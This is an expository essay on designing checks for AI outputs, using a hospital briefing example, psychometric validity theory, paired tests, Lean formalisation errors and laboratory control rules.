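# Designing checks that test an AI output and not an easy substitute for its quality

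## What it means to check an AI output

AI systems produce code, answers and reports faster than people can read them, so organisations that rely on these systems usually have some kind of check on the work before it reaches the user. An *output* is whatever the system delivers, such as a program, an answer or a report. A *check* is any procedure that passes or fails an output, whether a person, a program or another AI model runs it. The *target property* is the feature of the output that its user depends on, such as a claim being true or a program doing what the user asked.

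Target properties tend to be slow to inspect. An expert may need an afternoon to decide whether a medical claim is true, while a program can tell in a millisecond whether the sentence has a citation. Many checks therefore inspect a *proxy*, a feature that is easier to inspect than the target property and has tended to occur with it. Using a proxy is fine in itself. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare language models, as measurable proxies for abilities that nobody can measure directly. Proxies become a problem when outputs have the proxy but lack the target property, and still pass the check.

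A check can be wrong in two directions:

| | The check passes it | The check fails it |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound output** | correct acceptance | false rejection |
| **Defective output** | false acceptance | correct rejection |

"Sound" and "defective" describe only the target property. If the reader depends on the claims being true, a report with true claims and an ugly layout is sound. The check's verdict determines each output's column. Determining its row requires a *reference standard*, which is a more trusted verdict, such as an expert's. An organisation without one knows only each output's column.

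False rejections usually come to light because somebody looks again at the rejected work. For this reason, PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US audit regulator's standard on sampling, treats false rejection as less serious than false acceptance. An auditor who wrongly concludes that an account is misstated will do more work and ordinarily reach the right answer, so the mistake makes the audit less efficient. If the auditor wrongly accepts the account, the audit has failed to do its job.

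False acceptances can stay hidden for months. The auditing firm KPMG published a report on AI agents in October 2025 and had withdrawn it by mid-June 2026. By then, UBS, the UK's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London had all said that the report's descriptions of their AI systems were wrong, according to *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026). A healthcare report that Deloitte, another auditing firm, wrote for a Canadian province cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers, according to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025).

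The two errors need not be equally common. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each of 180 short science answers for ten listed elements. Zhu had constructed the answers and so knew the right verdicts. The model accepted 10.4% of the absent elements and rejected 0.1% of the present ones. Nearly all its mistakes were therefore wrong acceptances, which can't be seen from its overall error rate of 4.7%.

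### From generation to spot check

In a typical pipeline, a model generates an output and a program then runs automatic tests on it. These check that the file has the right structure, that required fields exist or, for code, that a set of test cases runs. Outputs that pass go to a *judge* (a language model that decides whether an output meets some requirement), a human reviewer, or both. Those that pass this review go to the user. Later, somebody rereads a few of the released outputs to look for errors the checks missed.

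According to *COVE* (2026), a paper on verification in company software, the dominant practice in industry is to generate an output first and check it afterwards, and checks that need further model calls often double or triple the cost. That is a good reason to run the cheap tests first. *Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML* (2026) describes a fuller process for models that support investigations of fraud and money laundering. Investigators first decide the right answers for example cases. Each version of the system then goes through fixed rule checks, comparison with reference answers, scoring by several judges against a *rubric* (a checklist of weighted items that add up to a score), a decision to promote or roll back, and monitoring after deployment. This process approves a version of the system rather than each output, so a version that passed can still produce a bad output.

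*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed practitioners on how they check deployed agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Of the 31 who answered, 74% relied on people, 52% used an AI judge and 42% used fixed rules; many combined these methods. This is a small sample from the second half of 2025. In some of the teams interviewed for the paper, a judge scores its confidence in each response. Experts review the low-confidence responses, and people also read a random sample of the high-confidence ones. Without that random sample, nobody would find the responses that the judge was confident about but got wrong.

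### Two thousand briefings a month

Consider a hospital committee that decides which treatments and devices the hospital will adopt. Each month it receives 2,000 briefings written by an AI system, each of 1,200 words with 20 citations. That makes 2.4 million words and 40,000 citations, which no committee will read, so approval rests on a checklist of eight items:

1. Every paragraph has a citation.
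2. The links open.
3. The references follow house format.
4. The length is within limits.
5. A limitations section exists.
6. No banned phrases occur.
7. The tone is neutral.
8. A second model scores the briefing at least 8 out of 10.

Suppose a briefing recommends a new wound dressing because it prevents infections. The study it cites compared wards and found fewer infections where staff used the dressing. But those wards also had more nurses, which explains the whole difference, and the dressing has no effect. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026) covers citations that are on topic but too weak to support the sentence they are attached to. It lists presenting an association as a cause among the common errors, along with presenting dated evidence as current and a range as an exact figure.

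The briefing passes all seven checks. Every paragraph, including the recommendation, has a citation, and the recommendation's link opens a real study. Format and length can be checked mechanically. The limitations section correctly notes that the study covered only a few hospitals, but that isn't the problem with the claim. "The dressing prevents infection" contains no banned phrase, and its tone is neutral. A reviewer could confirm all of this without reading the study, but would have to read it to see that the claim goes too far.

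Whether the second model is a real safeguard depends on what the hospital shows it. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an AI assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not settle the matter. A judge that saw only this reply found no error in three separate runs. When the same judge was also given the passages, it flagged the reply, because one of them gave a price range per square foot. Kumar and colleagues measured the effect across three judges by balanced accuracy. This is the average of the share of defective items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, so a coin toss would score 0.5. The judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Although their prices differed at least tenfold, the best judge without the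 source did far worse than the worst judge with it.

A judge might know the dressing study from its training, but the committee cannot count on that. It is also unclear what an 8 out of 10 would measure. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on ranking long research reports. Judges without a task-specific rubric did better at comparing reports than at scoring them one at a time, and a common error was to assess the wrong dimensions of a report.

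In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write cited reports on research questions, then checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the sentence that cited it. For the 11 frontier models, 94% to 100% of the links worked and 81% to 96% of the pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% of the citations passed the third check. Even at the best of these rates, four or five of the 20 citations in a hospital briefing would fail it.

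In those percentages, a citation failed the fact check if the page contradicted the claim, if the page was silent on it, or if the case was uncertain, so a failed citation doesn't necessarily mean a false claim. The fact-checker was itself a judge, which Onweller and colleagues calibrated by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts. Other measurements are higher. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%. The level of accuracy is therefore uncertain, and a second experiment by Onweller and colleagues is better evidence here because it compares each model only with itself. They let GPT-5.4 make more and more tool calls before writing. Between 2 calls and 150, the share of working links and the share of relevant pages both fell from 100% to 99.2%, while the share of citations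 that passed the fact check fell from 78.6% to 16.7%. A checklist that tests links would have given both sets of reports nearly the same marks.

The item "links open" used to be more useful. In *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests*, a test of a chat tool built on the older model GPT-4, researchers could confirm that only 60 of 162 references existed. A link test catches many bad references from a system like that. Now that nearly every link works, the item mostly produces false rejections. Onweller and colleagues found that paywalls and bot detection caused some of the failed links, and plenty of sound medical research is behind a paywall.

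Suppose that 200 of the 2,000 briefings have a false main claim. Suppose also that, since none of the eight items bears on that claim, 90% of the false briefings and 90% of the sound ones pass. The committee then receives 1,800 approved briefings, of which 180 are false, the same one in ten as before the check. A check with the error rates of Zhu's judge would let through about 21 of the 200, although that judge's task, spotting a listed element in a short answer, is surely easier than spotting a false claim in a briefing.

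### Three ways for a check to fail

**The check responds to the wrong feature.** Most of the hospital's items have this fault because they respond to format, length and phrasing, regardless of whether the main claim is true. The fault can be harder to see when the check's name describes the right feature. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study meant to count the false statements AI agents asserted. The study's judge counted any statement incompatible with the facts, including an agent's report of a teammate's mistake. Three other capable judges, scored in the same way, made the same error, so a better model would not have helped.

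Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, deliberately produced the fault in judges that had to notice when an answer cited a technical standard that a newer one had replaced. Given the texts of both standards, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 such cases. When Shah and colleagues kept the texts but added a line from an official-looking record that wrongly listed the old standard as in force, Gemini caught only 1, and GPT-5.5 dropped from 23 to 9. The verdicts had largely come to depend on the record. A hospital that gives its judge an incomplete list of withdrawn guidelines should expect it to miss outdated citations in a similar way.

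**The check responds to the right feature, but too weakly.** Here the verdict does depend on the target property, but so loosely that defects still get through. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) added growing numbers of factual errors to answers and measured how far the factuality scores fell. Scores from judges generally followed the errors less closely than scores from the other techniques. In the hospital, a judge has this weakness if it reads the dressing study and objects to the word "prevents" on only some runs. Running it several times or asking it a narrower question might be enough to fix this, but neither would fix the house-format item.

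**The check never reaches the items where the defects are.** Sampling the debts recorded in a company's books can't show an auditor whether other debts were left out, and PCAOB's standard gives nearly this example. Similarly, somebody could verify all 20 citations in a briefing and never learn that the AI system had left out a large trial that found no effect. Spot checks have the same problem if the hospital draws them only from briefings that scored below 8, because they would miss the dressing briefing, which scored above 8.

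One missed briefing does not show which fault let it through, but a small experiment can narrow it down. The experiment is to correct the claim about the dressing, change nothing else, and run the check many times on both versions. If the corrected version passes no more often than the false one, the check is responding to something other than whether the claim is true. If it passes somewhat more often, the check is weak. If the check always passes the corrected version and fails the false one, the most likely explanation is that nobody ran it on the original briefing, or that someone ran it without the study.

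Older professions have met each of these problems. Test theory, which grew up around psychological testing, concerns what a score means. Its central notion is *validity*, the degree to which a verdict supports the conclusion drawn from it. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Medical laboratories test their own checks. *Internal Quality Controls in the Medical Laboratory* (Gruber, Hausch and Mueller, 2024) explains that staff regularly run control samples of known value through the analysers and judge each control rule by how often it detects an error and how often it raises a false alarm. Auditors draw conclusions about all of a company's records from a sample of them. They distinguish the risk that the sample misrepresents the whole from the risk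 that their procedure would miss an error even if they applied it to every record. The hospital has removed only the first risk by running its eight items on all 2,000 briefings.

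## Whether a check responds to the property it names

When a briefing passes the hospital's eight items, the committee concludes that it can act on the recommendation. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about what justifies drawing such a conclusion from a test result. Their problem was harder than the hospital's, because nobody can observe a person's anxiety directly, whereas somebody could read the wound-dressing study. Their methods still apply, and they lead to an experiment that the hospital could run on any of its eight items.

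### From a score to a conclusion

The familiar way to validate a psychological test was to correlate its scores with a *criterion*, an outcome the test should predict. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) dealt with cases where no available criterion is good enough to define the quality being tested. It called such a quality a *construct*, an attribute that researchers postulate and expect to show up in test performance.

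Cronbach and Meehl made up an example in which a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That is enough for predicting sweating, but it doesn't establish that the test measures proneness to anxiety. The test might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students may also sweat when they fail. But the scores also correlate with fellow students' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with how badly electric shocks disrupt a person's thinking (0.55), which anxiety explains better than ambition. If the test measured ambition, the scores should also be related to social class and vocational aims, and they have almost no relation to either. Cronbach and Meehl called the whole web of expected relations a *nomological network*. A claim about what a test measures has to yield predictions within this network, and the claim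 is weakened if those predictions repeatedly fail.

The hospital can treat its second model's score in the same way. If the score measures accuracy, it should fall when somebody reverses a study's result and stay the same when somebody changes only the style of the references. It should also mostly agree with experts' verdicts, though those need not always remain the standard. Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that people first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with how hot things felt. Thermometers then turned out to give more regular results than touch and replaced it as the standard. An AI judge could likewise become more reliable than a tired expert, so a disagreement between them is a reason to check the cited study.

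Agreement between two measures is weaker evidence if they work in the same way. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) distinguishes *reliability*, which is agreement between very similar methods, from validity, which requires agreement between very different ones. It also calls for *discriminant* evidence that a measure does not agree too well with measures of something else. In one of its examples, a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated each other on several traits and took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. Ratings of honesty correlated 0.74 with ratings of courtesy but only 0.12 with honesty on the word-association test. The honesty ratings therefore had more to do with being rated by classmates than with honesty in particular.

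When two copies of one AI judge give the same verdict on a briefing, their agreement shows reliability and little else. Agreement between judges from different companies is slightly better evidence, but if both read only the briefing, both lack any information it leaves out. An expert who opens the cited study is using a truly different method. Discriminant evidence is also easy to collect. The hospital can ask its judge to score accuracy and writing style separately. If the accuracy scores follow the style scores more closely than they follow the expert's verdicts, the word "accuracy" in the prompt has little effect on what the judge measures.

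Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) named two threats that cover most of what can go wrong. *Construct underrepresentation* means that a test leaves out important parts of the construct. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that something outside the construct affects the scores. The validity chapter in the American Psychological Association's testing standards describes these threats as a test measuring less or more than its proposed construct. The hospital's checklist has both problems, since it leaves out whether the main claim is true and responds to house style.

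Irrelevant features can raise or lower scores. Messick's example of irrelevant difficulty is a test of subject knowledge that requires so much reading that poor readers score lower than their knowledge warrants. A link test has the same flaw if it fails a sound briefing because of a paywall. Irrelevant easiness arises when stray clues in a question let people answer correctly without the knowledge being tested. Similarly, a briefing may score well because its prose is calm and fluent.

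Messick acknowledged that deciding what is irrelevant takes some care. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but relevant to a test of "mathematical power" that includes communication. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with house format. A misplaced comma in a reference harms nobody, but a librarian may be unable to find a study if its reference lacks a year or journal. If readers depend on finding the study, those details are part of the target property, and the hospital should give them a separate, named check.

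### The chain from a pass to a decision

Messick's approach calls for many sorts of evidence, so an organisation with eight items and little time has to choose among them. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, proposed writing down every inference between the score and the decision, then testing the most doubtful one. Kane compared research without such a plan to a plane that is making excellent time but is lost.

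Kane's worked example is an algebra test used to place college students in either calculus or a remedial algebra course. This use of the test depends on calculus requiring algebra, the test measuring the relevant algebra, and the cutoff score being in the right place. It also depends on an assumption that usually goes unstated, that the remedial course teaches algebra effectively. If it doesn't, placing weak students in it does not help them, however well the test measures their algebra.

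For a briefing that passes the hospital's checklist, the chain looks like this:

| Inference | What the hospital assumes | How it could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Another reviewer, or another run of the judge, would also pass the briefing | Repeat the review |
| Extrapolation | A briefing that passes has a true main claim | Compare verdicts with the cited studies |
| Decision | The committee can act on a pass without reading the studies | Weigh the harm from the false briefings that pass against the cost of reading |

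A hospital might well start by repeating the review, because that is easy, and find that its link test gives the same result every time. That would strengthen the first inference, which nobody doubted. The weak inference is extrapolation, because none of the seven mechanical items tests the main claim.

*Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes* reduces Kane's method to two steps: stating the chain of inferences and then evaluating the evidence for it. Shepard (2016) argues that Kane's method answers the common complaint that the modern definition of validity is too broad to be practical, because the method identifies the claims that most need investigating, including those about intended and unintended consequences.

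### The dispute over what validity is

In *The concept of validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) rejected most of this tradition. They called a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. A mercury thermometer is valid for measuring temperature because heat makes the mercury expand. On this account, validity depends on how the test works, whether or not anyone has collected evidence of it. Messick, by contrast, defined validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions based on scores, and he included the social consequences of using the test.

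The best argument for the causal account is that good evidence can support a false conclusion. *Truth and evidence in validity theory* (2013) gives the example of phlogiston, which 18th-century chemists believed burning materials released. Their evidence supported their interpretation of their measurements, but phlogiston does not exist, so they can't have been measuring it. If validity depends on how well the evidence supports an interpretation, theirs would seem to have been valid at the time. *Primacy of theory?* (Ramminger and Jacobs, 2024) recounts that Borsboom and colleagues also thought it incoherent to hold both that a test measures attitudes to nuclear energy and that attitudes do not exist.

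Defenders of the broader view reply that people making decisions have only the evidence to go on. *Measuring the Nonexistent* (Zhao, 2023) reports Kane's protest that in many testing situations "talk of Truth seems hollow". It also discusses Shepard's example of the MCAT, the admission test for US medical schools. Students who hope to raise their scores take more science courses and fewer in the humanities, which makes the test worse at identifying who will do well in medical school. If validity is a fixed relation between scores and a real attribute, it's hard to say whether the relation changed because students chose other courses, or the test was never valid and its earlier success was misleading.

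Newton, in *The importance of ideas*, raises the different objection that a test can be valid on the causal definition and still be useless for measuring. An AI judge that objected to a false claim on one run in fifty, and never to a true one, would arguably be such a test. Newton adds that Borsboom and colleagues readily accept this conclusion. They can answer that usefulness is a separate question, and that calling both things validity only confuses people. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, makes roughly this argument from a less radical starting point. He argues that support for what a score means and support for how people use it are incompatible concerns, which people have conflated by using one word for both.

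For checks on AI outputs, Cizek's separation seems the most useful. The causal account requires a real attribute, and whether the dressing prevents infection meets that requirement because it is a matter of fact. But a judge's score of 8 out of 10 for "overall quality" may reflect no single attribute, only a mixture of fluency, length and coverage whose proportions change between topics. The committee can avoid that problem by asking about properties it could recognise in a briefing, such as whether the cited study supports the recommendation. Even if the judge answers that question well, whether the committee may skip the reading depends on how many errors get through and how much harm they do.

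### Why a correlation is not enough

Suppose the hospital introduced its house-format item years ago, when people wrote the briefings. Careful authors both formatted references and read the studies properly, so the item had some value. The table gives invented figures for 100 briefings by human authors and 100 by a model that formats every reference correctly.

| | Main claim true | Main claim false |
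|---|---:|---:|
| **Human authors**, format right | 72 | 8 |
| **Human authors**, format wrong | 8 | 12 |
| **Model**, format right | 80 | 20 |
| **Model**, format wrong | 0 | 0 |

Both groups have 20 false briefings. Among the human authors, the item rejects 12 of them and lets 8 through, so that the share of false briefings falls from 20% to 10% among those that pass. For two yes-or-no features, with the four cells of the table labelled a, b, c and d in reading order, the correlation is

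(ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)].

For the human authors this gives (72 × 12 − 8 × 8) / √(80 × 20 × 80 × 20) = 800 / 1,600 = 0.5, which many psychologists would consider a good result. For the model the formula gives zero divided by zero, because no briefing has the wrong format. The item passes all 100 briefings, and 20% of them are false, the same share as before the check.

The item is the same in both groups. Human authors' formatting and accuracy were correlated because careful authors got both right, not because one caused the other. The model can format references without reading the studies carefully, so the correlation the hospital measured on human authors does not show that the model's well-formatted references go with true claims. A correlation measured on one model may not last either, because a new version or training against the check can break it.

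A missing correlation does not prove that a check is bad, though. Ramminger and Jacobs repeat an example from Borsboom and colleagues in which somebody measures several rods of equal length. The correlation between the readings and the lengths is undefined there too, because the lengths do not vary, yet a metre stick is still a good way to measure length. In the model's briefings, the attribute does vary, since 80 claims are true and 20 are false, but the format item gives them all the same verdict. To tell these situations apart, somebody has to change the attribute and see whether the result changes.

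### The paired test

Correcting the false claim about the dressing and running the check again is half of such an experiment. In the full experiment, called a *paired test*, the tester first breaks the target property while keeping the proxy intact, then breaks the proxy while keeping the target property intact.

For the house-format item, the hospital starts with 20 briefings whose main claims an expert has confirmed and whose references follow house format. It makes two altered copies of each:

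- **False-claim copies.** An editor makes the main claim false, for example by changing "did not reduce infections" to "reduced infections", and leaves every reference as it was.
- **Bad-format copies.** An editor leaves the text alone and breaks the format of the references, for example by moving the year or dropping the italics. Every reference still leads to the right study.

The hospital shuffles the 60 briefings and runs the item on all of them, without telling the reviewer which are which. A house-format item that works as written will pass all 20 originals and all 20 false-claim copies, and fail all 20 bad-format copies. These counts are enough to show what the item responds to, without calculating a correlation.

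A different check might produce any of four patterns. Each interpretation below assumes that the check passes the originals, because a check that rejects everything would otherwise seem very sensitive.

| False-claim copies | Bad-format copies | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | Pass | The check responds to the claim and ignores the format, as the committee wants |
| Pass | Fail | The check responds to the format and ignores the claim |
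| Fail | Fail | The check responds to both, or to any sign of editing |
| Pass | Pass | The check responds to neither, responds too weakly to show it, or never ran |

Two of these patterns need a follow-up. If both sorts of copy fail, the editor should also test copies in which a sentence is reworded but keeps its meaning. If the check fails these too, it is reacting to clumsy edits. If it passes them, it probably responds to both the claim and the format, and the hospital should split it into two items so that a misplaced year doesn't cause a sound recommendation to fail. If both sorts of copy pass, the editor can try a cruder error, such as making a briefing recommend a dressing that its own summary describes as harmful. A check that misses even this either doesn't examine the claim or isn't running.

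The pattern the committee wants rules out dependence on reference format, but the check may still depend on length or tone, so each suspected proxy needs its own copies. The pattern also covers only the kind of false claim the editor planted, and errors that editors invent may be easier to spot than the ones models make.

Real judges rarely give results as clean as 20 and 0. Suppose the hospital runs the same test on its second model, which gives at least 8 out of 10 to 18 originals, 15 false-claim copies and 9 bad-format copies. Suppose also that no altered copy passes where its original failed. Adding a false claim then turns three passes into fails, and bad formatting turns nine. A judge's verdicts can also change by chance between runs. Three such changes would all go from pass to fail one time in eight, and nine would do so one time in 512. The hospital therefore has good evidence that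 its judge scores bad formatting lower, but hardly any that it detects false claims. Twenty briefings are enough to show a contrast like this one, but too few to estimate the detection rate well. A check that catches one false claim in seven would still miss all 20 about one time in 22.

Shah and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind when they gave their judges a misleading record, which changed a proxy but left the defect in place. Cronbach and Meehl described an earlier form of the method when they discussed coaching. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as the test score, the higher score is evidence in the test's favor. But if coaching improves only test-taking, a test whose scores rise with it is a poor measure of intellectual functioning.

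The dispute over how to define validity makes little difference here. For Borsboom and colleagues, changing the attribute and observing the outcome directly addresses the causal question. Messick also thought responses to experimental manipulation were probably more informative than the patterns of correlation researchers had mostly relied on.

### A hard case: a correct proof of the wrong statement

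Lean is a programming language and proof checker. A mathematician or an AI system writes a statement and its proof in Lean's formal language, and Lean verifies that every step follows from the rules of logic. This check seems the opposite of the house-format item, since it examines the substance of the work and does so consistently.

Lean does very well on the paired test when the target property is "this proof establishes this formal statement". It rejects a proof with a necessary step removed, however convincing the comments, and accepts a valid proof with ugly variable names and no comments.

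A reader usually depends on the theorem in the paper being true. A Lean proof shows this only if the formal statement means what the mathematician meant. For example, the twin prime conjecture states that there are infinitely many primes *p* for which *p* + 2 is also prime. One faithful version reads: for every natural number *N* there is a *p* such that *p* is greater than *N*, **and** *p* and *p* + 2 are both prime. Suppose the translator writes "implies" instead of "and": for every *N* there is a *p* such that **if** *p* is greater than *N*, then *p* and *p* + 2 are both prime. This is trivial to prove by choosing *p* = 0. Zero is never greater than *N*, so the "if" part is false, and logic counts an "if … then" statement with a false "if" part as true. Lean will correctly accept a proof of a line or two, although the proof has nothing to do with prime numbers.

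Translation errors can also make a true theorem unprovable. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. On paper, "if *a* − *b* = 0 then *a* = *b*" is true. A careless Lean version about natural numbers is false, because *a* = 3 and *b* = 5 are a counterexample. Every attempt to prove it in Lean will fail, and someone may conclude that the original mathematics was wrong.

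When the target property is "the theorem as meant is true", Lean therefore shows the same pattern in the paired test as the house-format item. It passes the valid proof of a mistranslated statement and fails a true, faithfully translated theorem whose proof has a gap. Lean itself did not change between the two tests. Messick located validity in the interpretation of a score, and Borsboom and colleagues located it in the relation between a test and a particular attribute. On either view, calling Lean valid makes sense only if we say what it is valid for.

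To measure how often formal statements are unfaithful, mathematicians who did not write the translations have to draw a sample and compare each statement with the original. The share of proofs that Lean accepts does not measure this. Looking for contradictory assumptions, from which anything follows, and trying small cases by hand are quicker and catch some of these errors. A surprisingly short proof of a hard theorem is also a warning sign.

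Two people can also translate the theorem independently and use Lean to prove their versions equivalent, which is convergent evidence in Campbell and Fiske's sense. The equivalence proof is informative only if it doesn't rely on proofs of the two versions themselves. Any two proven statements imply each other, so Lean would certify them as equivalent even if one concerned primes and the other triangles. An AI judge could compare the formal and informal statements instead, but it would need its own paired test, which could start by changing "and" to "implies" in 20 statements.

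### How benchmark builders argue for validity

Thousands of people rely on language model benchmarks as checks, so the people who build them have good reason to ask what a score means. Bean and colleagues studied how far benchmark builders do this. The study began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, most published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine experts then selected the final 445 and answered a set of questions about each.

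| Feature of the benchmark | Share |
|---|---:|
| Defines what it sets out to measure | 78.2% |
| Uses constructed tasks, at least in part | 40.7% |
| Takes all its items from data that happened to be at hand | 12.3% |
| Takes some of its items from such data | 27.0% |
| Scores by exact match with an answer, at least in part | 81.3% |
| Scores with a language model as judge, at least in part | 17.1% |
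| Uses human ratings, at least in part | 13.0% |
| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |

Fewer than 10% of the articles used complete real-world tasks. Definitions were common, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of them to be contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Some articles compared their results with another benchmark of something similar (35.2%), with human performance (32.4%) or with a more realistic setting (31.2%). By Campbell and Fiske's standard, nearly all of the articles should have made the first comparison.

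The decimals make these percentages look more precise than they are. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the articles, and their agreement averaged 0.524, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Bean and colleagues also compared the screening model with human labels on only 50 articles. It scored 84% on F1, a measure that combines how many relevant articles it kept with how many of the kept articles were relevant. The experts could remove articles the model had wrongly kept, but they were unlikely to recover those it had wrongly dropped. The review ends with 2024, so it cannot show whether practice has improved since then.

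Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark builders should define the phenomenon they want to measure, measure only that phenomenon, choose representative items, and acknowledge the limits of any reused data. They should also prepare for contamination (test questions turning up in a model's training data), use statistics to compare models, analyse errors, and justify the benchmark's validity.

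The advice to measure only the phenomenon applies most directly to a review checklist. Of the benchmarks, 21.1% required output in a strict format such as JSON, so a model can fail them by misplacing a bracket. Bean and colleagues suggest testing the formatting skill separately and allowing retries. Error analysis also helps, because if most failures are formatting errors, the benchmark is measuring formatting.

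Bean and colleagues try out their recommendations on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Solving these takes reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning, and models did much worse on newly written questions of the same type, which suggests that they had seen some of the originals in training. Bean and colleagues still consider GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics questions, but they are more cautious about treating the same score as a measure of "logical reasoning". That inference needs its own evidence, much as the hospital needs further evidence to get from "the references are in order" to "the treatment works".

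Bean and colleagues' eighth recommendation, to justify validity, is also the easiest to appear to satisfy. They credited roughly half of the articles with evidence of validity, but in some of these the evidence was only a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better. Cronbach and Meehl had written in 1955 that "rationalization is not construct validation," complaining about test developers who offered an elaborate set of reasons in place of results.

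## How often a check catches an error of a given size

The paired test shows what a check responds to. If it shows that the hospital's judge reacts to false claims and ignores reference format, the committee still doesn't know how many false claims the judge misses, or whether it misses only trivial ones. Since the 1970s, medical laboratories have quantified how often their checks catch an error of a given size, because a badly adjusted analyser produces wrong blood results that look like right ones.

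### Control samples and control charts

A laboratory that measures glucose runs control samples of known level. Even a well-adjusted analyser gives slightly different readings each time, so staff must first find out how much variation is normal. They need the mean and the *standard deviation* (SD), which measures how widely the readings scatter around the mean. In *Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories*, Giannoli, Albarede and colleagues (2021) repeat the usual advice to calculate the mean from 10 measurements over 10 days and the SD from 20 measurements. If the mean is 100, the SD is 2 and the readings follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between 96 and 104, and 99.7% between 94 and 106.

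Staff plot each new reading on a *control chart*, which has horizontal lines at the mean and at 1, 2 and 3 SD on either side. They then apply rules to decide whether to accept the *run*, the batch of patient samples that goes with those control readings. The best-known are the Westgard rules, which James Westgard defines in *"Westgard Rules" and Multirules*.

| Rule | Staff reject the run when | Example |
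|---|---|---|
| 1-2s | one reading is more than 2 SD from the mean | 105 |
| 1-3s | one reading is more than 3 SD from the mean | 107 |
| 2-2s | two readings in a row are more than 2 SD from the mean, on the same side | 105, 105 |
| R-4s | one reading in a run is more than 2 SD above the mean and another more than 2 SD below | 105, 95 |
| 4-1s | four readings in a row are more than 1 SD from the mean, on the same side | 103, 104, 103, 103 |
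| 10x | ten readings in a row are on the same side of the mean | ten readings of 101 |

In Westgard's original scheme, 1-2s was only a warning for staff to apply the other rules. R-4s tests for *random error*, where the readings scatter more than they should. The 2-2s, 4-1s and 10x rules test for *systematic error*, where something has shifted all the readings in one direction.

### The power function

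A rule's *power function* gives the chance that the rule rejects a run, for each size of error. This chance is the false-rejection rate when the error is zero, and otherwise the detection rate for errors of that size.

Westgard QC's *Power Function Graphs* works through the simplest case, the 1-3s rule with one control, which rejects a run if the control reading is more than 3 SD from its usual average. If the analyser shifts upward by 3 SD, the new average is on the limit, so half the readings fall beyond it and the rule catches the shift 50% of the time. If it shifts by 2 SD, the limit is 1 SD above the new average. About 16% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so the rule catches the shift about 16% of the time.

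US laboratories have to run at least two controls. Write *δ* for the shift and *c* for the limit, both in SDs, and Φ(*x*) for the share of a bell curve below *x*. One reading stays within the limits with probability Φ(*c* − *δ*) − Φ(−*c* − *δ*). If the two readings vary independently, both stay inside with the square of that probability, and the rule rejects in all other cases:

chance of rejection = 1 − [Φ(*c* − *δ*) − Φ(−*c* − *δ*)]²

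Under rule 1-2s with no shift, each reading has a 95.45% chance of staying inside the limits. Squaring this gives a 91.1% chance that both readings do, so the rule rejects 8.9% of good runs. After a 2 SD shift, each reading has a 50% chance of staying inside. Both do so 25% of the time, so the rule catches the shift 75% of the time. The last column below is for laboratories that reject a run if it breaks either 1-3s or 2-2s.

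| Shift | 1-2s | 1-3s | 1-3s or 2-2s |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (false rejection) | 8.9% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 1 SD | 29.4% | 4.5% | 6.4% |
| 2 SD | 75.0% | 29.2% | 40.9% |
| 3 SD | 97.5% | 75.0% | 86.7% |
| 4 SD | 99.9% | 97.5% | 99.3% |

Rule 1-2s catches the most errors at every size, but a laboratory that tests for 20 substances should expect one or two false alarms from it in every round of controls. Gruber and colleagues therefore advise against using it as the default rejection rule. *Refining quality control strategies in highly automated laboratories* (Costa-Pallaruelo, García-Osuna and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 59% of laboratories worldwide nevertheless apply it to everything they measure.

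### Starting from the largest tolerable error

Choosing a column of that table requires knowing which errors matter. If doctors can tolerate a glucose result that is wrong by up to 8 units (4 SD), the analyser's shift has to be smaller than that, because random variation adds to it. Laboratories usually subtract 1.65 SD, since 5% of a bell curve lies further than that above its mean. The largest tolerable shift is then 4 − 1.65 = 2.35 SD, at which about 5% of patients' results would be wrong by more than 8 units.

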